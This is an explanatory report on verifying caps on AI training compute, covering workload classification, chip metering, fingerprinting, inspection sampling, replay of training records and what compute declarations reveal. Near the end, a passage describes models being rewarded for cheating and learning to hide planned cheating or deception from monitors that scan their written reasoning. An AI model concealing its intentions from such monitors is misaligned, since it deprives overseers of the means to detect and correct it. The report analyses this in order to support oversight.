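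Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. By the count given earlier, it takes about 10N operations per generated token, and 4N of these are forward passes, which chips also perform in inference. A classifier might label that part of the run as inference, although it would count towards a cap on total training compute. The verifier would need to know which inference served customers and which produced training data, and a chip's power draw may look much the same in both cases.

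Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding some of this difficulty by restricting what groups of chips can do. An operator would divide its inference chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but only a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to customers, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would check the cables and would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

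At 40 per cent utilisation, an isolated group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so under that cap the verifier could leave these chips out of its accounts. The group would need only seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴, so under the MIRI cap the groups would have to be smaller or the verifier would have to keep checking them. Newer training methods need much less communication between chips, which could make any fixed limit on the connection less effective over time.

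### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research, and "requires R&D" that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The lowest rating is "speculative". Four of the mechanisms bear directly on compute accounting:

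| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against operators who try to mislead it |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work in combination with other signals |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |

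Some of these ratings need qualifying. The workload classification rating relies partly on the 95 per cent figure from the Supercloud, although Gargiulo and Kulp have since provided better support for it. The April 2026 paper also objected that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson has now measured one, but only for a single chip. The rating for billing records covers only how easy they are to collect, and a rival state would still have to decide whether to believe them.

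On-chip metering would remove much of the estimation, because the chip would count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Adapting these would be the cheapest option but also the weakest against a determined operator, because the counters were built for debugging and the chip's control software can access them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) makes the more general point that current chips offer few measurements an outsider can trust.

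Two other designs would build in more protection. One would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each tracking how much computing the operator was still permitted to do. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The other would use a sealed enclosure like the one proposed for location checks, with a processor that also monitored the chip's instructions and data and counted its operations. The enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but the design would depend entirely on one device, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours existing counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and sealed enclosures for international agreements.

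Even a perfect counter would give only the number of operations, so the verifier would still need declarations to tell whether 10²⁵ operations belonged to one training run, to fifty, or to inference. Developing metered chips would also take leading chip companies 18 months to four years, according to an estimate the paper cites, and it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. If the companies started at the beginning of 2027, metered chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

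## How can a declared training run be checked?

Meters can show roughly how much computing a data centre did, but the verifier depends on the operator to declare how that computing was divided among training runs. The simplest declaration is a usage log, which lists each job's chips, dates, type of work and total compute. The most detailed is a training record, which contains everything needed to repeat the run.

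A usage log is easy to keep and reveals little, but it is also easy to falsify. Suppose an operator trains one model with 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over a cap of 10²⁴, and logs it as two runs of 9 × 10²³. The total chip-hours, power use and number of operations are the same either way, so compute accounting would not detect the violation. A full and accurate record would, because it would show that the second run started from a half-trained model.

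Scher and Thiergart combine the two approaches. Data centres keep a register of what their chips did, and the verifier re-runs part of the declared work to test whether the register is accurate. The verifier would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### What the record has to contain

The record that Shavit describes contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the operator saves during the run. The settings include the random seed. Training programs use random numbers to choose the model's starting parameters and to shuffle the data, and a program that starts from the same seed generates the same numbers again.

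A checkpoint has to hold more than the model's parameters. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for auditing fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a client's data. The system's checkpoints also include the running averages used to decide how far to adjust each parameter, the state of the random number generator, and the program's place in the data and in its schedule of settings. If any of these were missing, the repeated run might differ from the original, and an honest operator could fail the check.

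All this takes a lot of storage. Shavit expects a single checkpoint of a large model to need terabytes. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that also saves intermediate results from inside the model. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it needed 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

### Tying the record to the chips

A detailed record could still describe a run that never happened, or leave out one that did. Shavit's answer is to have the chips themselves take fingerprints of whatever model they are training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it, with millions or billions of values. Those values depend on the whole history of the run, and Shavit thinks it would be very hard to arrive at the same piece by another route. The procedure has five steps:

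1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the piece of the model in its memory to the operator's storage. It also keeps a hash of the piece, a short code that would change if any value in the piece changed. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in a fake model just beforehand.
2. The operator saves a training record for every run and gives the verifier hashes of its contents. These act as a commitment: they reveal nothing useful about the record, but the operator can no longer alter it without the verifier noticing.
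3. Inspectors pick chips at random and either visit them or have them shipped to a neutral site. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The verifier chooses segments of the matching record. The operator loads them into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure, which confirms that the material matches the earlier hashes. The cluster then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint or with the piece from the chip.
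5. If the record passes, the cluster checks it against the rule, for example by adding up the training compute, and reports only whether the operator passed.

The physical inspection is needed because an operator with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security. Doing so usually damages the chip, and Shavit expects inspectors to be able to spot the damage.

Operators would have to keep records even for small runs, because a piece of a small model looks much like a piece of a large one. A bigger difficulty is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way for firmware to detect training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt. The verifier could then vouch only for the chips the operator had agreed to include.

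### How many chips to inspect

Shavit derives the number of chips that inspectors must check in each round:

chips per round = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

Here p is the chance of detection the verifier wants, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the forbidden run and holds a fingerprint from it. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of operations a chip can do per day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the total number of chips the operator has. Each chip takes an average of f fingerprints per day, and inspectors come every Tₘ days.

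Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, each chip takes a fingerprint about every ten days, and inspectors come every 30 days. At peak speed, 32 chips could do 10²⁴ operations in a year. The chance of picking one of them is 0.032 per cent, and about 95 per cent of them would hold a fingerprint after 30 days, so q is about 0.0003. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to check about 630 chips per round, or 7,600 a year. Larger runs are much easier to catch:

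| Size of run (H) | Chips needed to finish in a year | Checks a year for a 90% chance | Checks a year for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 7,600 | 15,300 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 317 | 760 | 1,530 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,171 | 75 | 150 |

The figures are conservative in one respect, because real training is slower than peak speed and would occupy more chips. But they apply only to runs that reach twice the size in the first column, since a fingerprint from the first 10²⁴ operations doesn't prove that the run continued past that point. A verifier that wanted to detect large runs before they passed the cap could set H at half the cap, which would double the number of checks.

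An operator would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because those chips would go through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Splitting the run among several companies would work better, but inspectors could counter it by treating all the world's chips as one pool. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232 inspectors, if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same arithmetic, enforcing the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300.

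### Repeating part of a run

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier has to choose segments. The basic method is proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. As Shavit describes it, the verifier takes a checkpoint Wᵢ, repeats the next k training steps with the recorded data and gets a new version, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if this is close enough to the recorded checkpoint:

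‖W′ᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small differences between one run of a program and the next.

Later researchers found ways to construct false records that passed the original test. The test's tolerance is part of the problem, because a cheat can make many small changes that each stay within it. Checking an agreement between states would also be harder than the problem Jia and colleagues set out to solve. They were guarding against a thief who had the finished model but not the record of its training. A state that broke an agreement would have the true record to work from, and might use more computing on the forgery than it had used on the run.

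Shavit therefore defines a stricter standard, "proof-of-training-transcript", which judges a method by the most computing time the verifier needs to check a record and the least time anyone would need to forge a record that passes. A good method keeps the checking time low and makes the forging time impractically high. In 2023 no method had been proven to meet this standard.

The verifier does have some advantages. The operator must commit to a record before it knows which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. An agreement could also require every run to start from random parameters generated from a short seed, so that operators could not present one long run as several short ones. Operators could also commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot yet know what the chips' fingerprints will be. This last idea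 is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training.

Proof-of-training-data, a related method, tries to establish which data a model was trained on. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) object in *OPEN-1B* that this method and proof-of-learning give only probabilistic assurance. Both could miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), because a few data points are enough to plant one. This is a serious weakness if a rule forbids certain training data, but it matters less for a cap on compute, since a few extra examples use almost no compute.

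But even a large breach of a compute cap might leave only a small flaw in the record. An operator could train secretly for weeks between two checkpoints and claim that only the usual number of steps separated them, which would make just one segment of the record false. By the formula Xia and colleagues use, a verifier that checks 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding a single false step, and a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one if ten are false. Random checks are therefore a weak defence against this kind of cheating. The chips' fingerprints are a better defence, because any from the secret weeks would match nothing in the record.

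The verifier could also look first at segments where the model changed unusually fast, as Jia and colleagues suggested. Xia and colleagues tested a similar idea, ranking training steps by how unusual the operator's own reported measurements were. The top 15 per cent included 9 of 15 steps at which they had secretly raised the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment), but only 1 of 15 at which they had skipped an adjustment. Prioritising unusual steps cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests designed around the first kind of cheating, but increased it by 38 per cent in a test designed around the second. The sample sizes in these tests also relied on knowing where the false steps were, which a real verifier would not.

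### Why the same program gives different answers

The verifier needs a tolerance because a repeat on present hardware often doesn't give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

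Training involves many long sums, which chips split into parts and add up in parallel. The order of addition depends on how many chips share the work and which version of a routine the software selects. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which studies inference, the software and the shape of the inputs usually fix this order completely. The exceptions are routines in which parts of the chip add to a shared total as they finish, so the order can change each time. Different chip models also group their sums differently, and an operator can't change that with software.

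The differences start in the last digits but grow as training continues. They are also larger in the lower-precision number formats that developers have begun to use. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on two chips and on four, then compared its predictions. The number of predicted tokens that changed was 18 times as high with a 4-bit format as with the usual 16-bit one.

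### What exact repetition costs

The least time-consuming solution is to perform the calculations in the same order every time on the same equipment. Rhyner and colleagues report that Megatron Core, Nvidia's software for training large models, can do this with about 2 per cent more time. The results are guaranteed to match only on the same arrangement of chips, so to repeat a segment of a run on 10,000 chips, the verifier would need 10,000 chips of its own, although for a much shorter time.

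Xia and colleagues also require matching hardware and software. They repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every result matched to the last digit. In a separate trial, they planted three falsehoods in the record of a 100-step run and had a verifier check ten random steps. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, which contained one of the falsehoods, a misreported measurement. Checks aimed at the other two falsehoods caught them. All of these tests used fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which is still far from training a large model from scratch.

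Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went further and trained a whole language model so that anyone can repeat any step on different hardware, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. Their software makes every machine add in the same order and round the same way. It also replays the whole cluster's work one piece at a time, so a single machine can do the check. The run took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as it would have with ordinary software. The model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which comes to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, too small to trigger even the approval requirement in the MIRI draft.

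Rhyner and colleagues found a way to get the same result on different chips with less computation. If a sum involves no rounding, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. With 4-bit numbers, more than 99 per cent of the results in the matrix multiplications they examined involved no rounding. Their software identifies most of these cases with little computation and uses slower, exact arithmetic for the rest. In a 200-step test, an 8-billion-parameter model came out identical on AMD and Nvidia chips.

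Jin and colleagues accept small differences between the original run and the repeated segments, and keep the segments short because these differences grow with length. Most of the overhead comes from computing hashes.

| Method | When a repeat is identical | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Same chips in the same arrangement | 2% |
| Xia and colleagues | Matching hardware and software | 13–50% for a 7-billion-parameter model |
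| Rhyner and colleagues | Different arrangements, and AMD or Nvidia chips | 12–61% at larger input sizes |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia chips, ordinary processors and Apple chips | 420–580% |
| Jin and colleagues | Never guaranteed; uses a tolerance | 11–36% for two language models |

The percentages come from different models and baselines, so they are only roughly comparable. Shavit argued that operators would accept an overhead of 1 per cent far more readily than one of 20 per cent, and every method in the table except Megatron Core can exceed 20 per cent. A verifier could instead leave the operator's training unchanged and simulate its chips afterwards. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes simulators that run on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduced 100,000 small matrix multiplications from Nvidia chips, but it leaves applying them to a whole model to future work.

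The verifier also needs substantial compute. Repeating just 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which would keep a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s busy for about a month. Even when exact repetition works, a mismatch can come from a hardware fault as well as from cheating, so the parties would need an agreed way to investigate mismatches before anyone made an accusation.

### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid

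Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is one of two companies trying to turn these methods into working systems. It is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Network taps copy the data travelling over the cables, and the verifier can compare that copy with a recomputation of the declared work. Amodo hopes such systems could eventually prove, among other things, that a training run is following agreed code and data.

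The startup Lucid Computing describes its own pilot in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The first version of the system tests claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. To check what the chips are doing, it compares the operator's list of jobs with measurements such as power use, which is closer to compute accounting than to replay. Lucid plans to develop recomputation during the project, which is due to last 18 months.

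The most useful part of Lucid's plan may be that the institute decides how to attack the system without telling Lucid in advance, and that the results will be public even if the system fails. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested their own methods, often against cheating they had designed themselves. Lucid cites a status report by Amodo, which found that nobody had begun this kind of attack testing for recomputation and that work on securing the computers for it was behind schedule.

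Neither company's description of its pilot includes test results. Lucid acknowledges that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. Its 16 H100s are few enough that the MIRI draft would let their owner keep them unmonitored.

### What the verifier needs to see

Replay gives much better evidence than a usage log because it uses the actual model, data and code, but it can also expose them. In Xia and colleagues' system, the auditor receives the checkpoints and training data for every segment it checks. Donaghy and colleagues avoid the need for confidentiality by publishing everything, which a state that regards its best models as strategic assets would never do. Jin and colleagues keep the model on the operator's premises and repeat small blocks of the work in a secure area of a processor, so the client sees only the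 result. But they assume that nobody can break into the secure area, and a rival state might not accept that.

Checking fewer segments saves computing but does much less to protect the operator's secrets. To repeat a few steps near the end of a run, the verifier needs a checkpoint of an almost finished model, the code that trained it, and some of the data. Anyone who kept a copy of that checkpoint would have nearly everything the operator spent months of computing to produce.

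## What do compute figures and training records reveal about a model?

A checkpoint reveals the model itself, but most records an agreement might use reveal much less. The simplest declaration is a single number, such as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A rival that received only this number would probably start by estimating the model's size.

### From compute to size

The formula C ≈ 6ND has two unknowns, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so the rival needs a second equation. The usual choice comes from experiments that DeepMind published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. They suggested that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best model from about 20 tokens per parameter, or D ≈ 20N. The total is then about 120N², and

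N ≈ √(C ÷ 120) = √(2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 120) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹

The rival would conclude that the model has about 410 billion parameters and that the operator trained it on about 8 trillion tokens. Small errors in the compute total barely change these estimates, because they scale with its square root. If the true compute were 30 per cent higher than the declared figure, the parameter estimate would rise by only 14 per cent.

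The assumption of 20 tokens per parameter matters much more. Many recent models are sparse, or mixture-of-experts, models. Two technical reports give enough detail to test the assumption on such models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one from Arcee AI. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token, is a useful comparison. The compute figures below use 6ND with active parameters and exclude reinforcement learning.

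| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters by the 20-token rule | Actual parameters | Tokens by the rule | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 563 billion | 405 billion | 11 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 284 billion | 49 billion active, 1.6 trillion in total | 5.7 trillion | 33 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 144 billion | 13 billion active, 284 billion in total | 2.9 trillion | 32 trillion |
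| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 105 billion | 13 billion active, 400 billion in total | 2.1 trillion | 17 trillion |

For Llama the estimate is about 40 per cent too high. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it is nearly six times the number of active parameters and just over a sixth of the total. DeepSeek also trained this model on about 670 tokens per active parameter, far more than the rule recommends. Developers train smaller models for longer because running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. Reaching a given standard with a smaller model takes more training compute, but with enough customers the developer saves money overall.

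If the operator in the example had followed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proportions, its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been enough to train a model with 2.3 trillion parameters, 70 billion of them active, on 47 trillion tokens. The declared total fits this model just as well as one with 410 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens.

Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty. It is part of post-training, which comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the resources behind AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that until recently most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to benefit from much more post-training, so an outsider can no longer assume that post-training's share of compute is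 negligible. If half of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, the 20-token rule would give 290 billion parameters instead of 410 billion.

Synthetic data makes a model's compute total ambiguous. A large model can write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. DeepSeek's use of distillation creates a similar ambiguity. The company trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. A declaration could present this as one run or as many. If it gave only a combined total, the rival would learn very little about the final model's size.

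The total reveals much more if the rival already knows one of the other quantities. If DeepSeek had kept its model secret and declared only the total of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a spy had reported that the training data was 33 trillion tokens, the rival could have divided the total by 6D to get 49 billion active parameters, which is exactly right. An agreement that requires the total and either N or D therefore effectively requires all three.

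### From compute to capability

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past results, that predict how a model's performance improves with more compute. In one version, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. The original GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They relate capability to compute like this:

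capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training method. In three generations of Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Ten times the compute with the same method would therefore add about 0.39, or roughly eight months of progress at the rate the best models were improving.

A declared total shows how much compute a developer used but not how efficiently, and efficiency varies a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of knowledge and reasoning. On average, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, but across all the models it explained only 32 per cent of the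 variation. Even within a single company, one model could be more than 40 times as efficient as another.

A compute total is therefore most informative about the largest models, which are the ones a cap would forbid. If every developer trained just below 10²⁴ FLOP, their declared totals would be almost the same, so a rival would learn little from them. Any difference in capability would come from the developers' methods, and a rival would have a stronger motive to steal those because it could no longer make up for worse methods by using more chips.

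Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it and have little need to predict its capability. But if they also know how much compute it took to train, they can work out how efficient the developer's methods are. Suppose two public models score equally well, and their developers declare 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first developer's method is then about ten times as efficient, which makes that developer the more valuable target for espionage. For a released model, this may be the most sensitive information that an accurate compute total reveals.

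Training methods also improve over time, so the same amount of compute later produces a more capable model. Estimates of the rate vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several lower estimates of around three- to fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a much higher estimate by tracking whichever models achieve a given score with the least compute.

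For a rival trying to interpret a declaration of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP made two years from now, the choice of estimate makes an enormous difference:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Run with today's methods that would be equally capable |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3 to 4 times | 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
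| MIRI | 60 times | 7.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The highest figure is 400 times the lowest. The causes of the improvement are also uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that most of it may come from better data, although people usually credit better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains it reconstructs at 2023 levels of compute to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. If the same is true of future methods, progress would be slower under a low compute cap, and a rival could interpret compute totals with more confidence.

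The link weakens further after training, because a model can do better if it spends more computation, known as inference compute, on each answer. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford calculated from OpenAI's results that increasing inference compute 100-fold gives the same gain as increasing reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold. DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter of the pretraining compute of its V4-Pro, but achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks when given a larger budget for reasoning. It remained weaker on knowledge and on the hardest tasks that involve acting independently. To judge what a state could do with a model, a rival would also want to know how many chips were available to run it.

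### What a series of declarations adds

A series of compute totals describes the models an operator has already trained and also suggests what it will do next. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. An operator that declared 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 10²⁶ the next would be keeping pace. If it declared only 4 × 10²⁵ in the second year, a rival might suspect a shortage of chips or power. If it declared nothing for a year while its number of registered chips kept increasing, the rival might expect a very large training run.

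Declarations made before training begins would be even more useful, because the people handling applications for approval under the MIRI draft would learn about the next generation of models months before any customer did.

Small runs may reveal more than large ones, because developers test methods on small models before committing to a large run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes such experiments as essential preparation. A log of twenty similar runs, each somewhat larger than the last, would suggest that a lab was working out how its method scales and that a much larger run was coming. If the entries included N and D, a rival could also see which ratios of N to D the lab had tried and which it had kept.

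Experiments account for a large part of development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and it uses $200 million as a rough cost for pretraining GPT-4.5. A rule that covered only large runs would leave most of this work private, but an operator could cheat by presenting one long run as many short ones.

A rival that saw only a developer's large training runs could easily conclude, wrongly, that the developer was slowing down. OpenAI had typically increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training. OpenAI was also spending more on experiments, so its total development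 compute probably went up.

Benchmarks gave a better picture of the trend. Epoch AI combines many of them into a single index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores alone could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration, so a government would need other evidence before acting on an alarm.

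### What outsiders can already estimate

How much a compute declaration reveals depends on what rivals already know. Epoch AI's public database covers more than 3,700 models, many of them from companies that never announced how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers estimate the missing figures. The researchers count operations if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of data. Otherwise, they look for reports about the chips and the length of the training run. OpenAI said that ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format and 30 per cent utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

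When even this information is missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the amount that would explain the new model's results. Epoch AI used this method to look for Chinese models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting from two public leaderboards.

Epoch AI expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 for 90% of the compute estimates it rates "confident", a factor of 10 for 90% of those it rates "likely" and a factor of 31 for 90% of those it rates "speculative". Ho and colleagues' formula equates a threefold error in compute with about four months of progress at the frontier, a tenfold error with about eight months and a 31-fold error with a little over a year. An exact declaration would remove that uncertainty, but the rival would still not know how good the training method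 was.

Estimating a released model's training compute from benchmarks assumes that its developer is about as efficient as others, so the estimate can't show whether the developer is more efficient. Epoch AI itself warns against using such estimates to study how compute affects performance. A true declaration of the total would provide this missing information, which is another reason to think that a total mainly reveals efficiency when the model is already released.

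Outsiders also know a good deal about the hardware. Epoch AI tracks data-centre construction through satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. It also lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year. Epoch AI has also compared what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on their final training runs with their total spending on compute for research, using the companies' published accounts. In September, its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced public estimates of how much computing five leading developers use.

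An intelligence agency presumably knows at least this much. There is much less public evidence about models that a company uses only internally or that a military trains for itself, because outsiders can't run benchmarks on them and nobody writes a technical report. A declaration might be the first sign that such a model existed. A state would have good reason to keep the declared compute figure secret, even if it published compute figures for its commercial models.

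### Details that leak from measurements

Measurements can reveal details of a model that its developer did not mean to disclose. In September 2026, Epoch AI timed how long four models from OpenAI and Anthropic took to begin answering prompts of different lengths. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. According to the fitted curves, adding 10,000 tokens delayed the start of an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by 0.07 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and by 0.22 seconds for a prompt of a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the delay was 0.13 seconds in both cases.

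Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have made very different choices about how their models handle long prompts. It reached this conclusion with only 262 requests, sent through the services that ordinary customers use. The results for Claude Opus 5, the other Anthropic model, were noisier. Later measurements suggested that OpenAI had changed something between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, because the part of the delay that grows with the square of prompt length fell by 59 per cent. Timing can't show what changed, and the change might have been in the software that serves the model.

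Someone with instruments inside the data centre could learn much more. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture and settings from a chip's magnetic emissions, or from the data passing between the chip and its memory. In other experiments, a program on the same machine worked them out from power readings, activity counters or timing. Many developers no longer publish their models' architecture, which includes the number of layers and how they connect.

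The sensor that Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognise training detected the brief change in current at the end of each step. A recording that detailed might also contain clues about the model's structure. A single meter for the whole building averages over thousands of chips, so it probably reveals much less about the model, but it is also much weaker evidence of what the chips were doing. This trade-off makes compute accounting harder, because even an operator that was complying would have reason to object to the more detailed sensor.

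### What a full record shows about safety

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that a verifier can learn little from total training compute about whether a state is keeping most of the rules an AI agreement might contain, such as requiring approval of models before deployment or banning uses like fraud. It therefore proposes capturing enough evidence to identify every forward pass, since a verifier could in principle use such complete evidence to check almost any rule. The same evidence could also support almost any safety assessment.

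A full training record can show whether dangerous material was in the training data. For example, a developer might remove detailed laboratory protocols for growing viruses so that the model never learns them. A verifier with the data could search for such protocols and find any that the developer had missed. But if a protocol was absent, the verifier could not tell whether the developer had filtered it out or never collected it. To judge the filter, the verifier would need the original data and the filtering code, which a record made for repeating the training run need not include. Sharing these is also risky, because they would reveal what the developer considered too dangerous to train on, and that would help someone looking for dangerous material.

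The record also shows what the developer rewarded during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* outlines how DeepSeek trained each specialist with reward models, which are separate models that score the specialist's attempts against criteria for its area. A full record would add the reward models, the tasks and the individual scores. A verifier could use these to see whether a developer had ever rewarded a model for refusing to help with a weapon, or had given it a full score for finishing a task by cheating. Because a reward model is a neural network, the verifier would have to test it on examples to find out which answers it scores highly.

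Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can scan this text for signs that a model plans to deceive them, but the scan works only if the model writes down what it is actually planning. If training penalises any mention of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. The training record would show whether the training scores depended on the written reasoning or only on the final answer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists a promise to keep reasoning monitorable as its first example rule, and compute totals would not help check whether a developer had kept that promise.

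This check would have to cover more than the final stage of training. DeepSeek's final model learned by imitating the specialists, and a model trained this way could pick up habits of concealment from its teachers. If the record began with this distillation, a verifier might see no pressure on the reasoning, even if the specialists' training had included a great deal of it.

Dated logs and checkpoints can also show when the operator tested the model and which version it tested. Together with the release date, they would show whether the operator released the model before testing it, or tested an early version and then trained it for another month. The training data might contain the test questions, in which case a good score would mean little. Between rivals, this information is sensitive in a different way from the model's size. A government that learned that its rival's leading laboratory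 had rushed its tests could use that against its rival in public, even if the laboratory had broken no rule.

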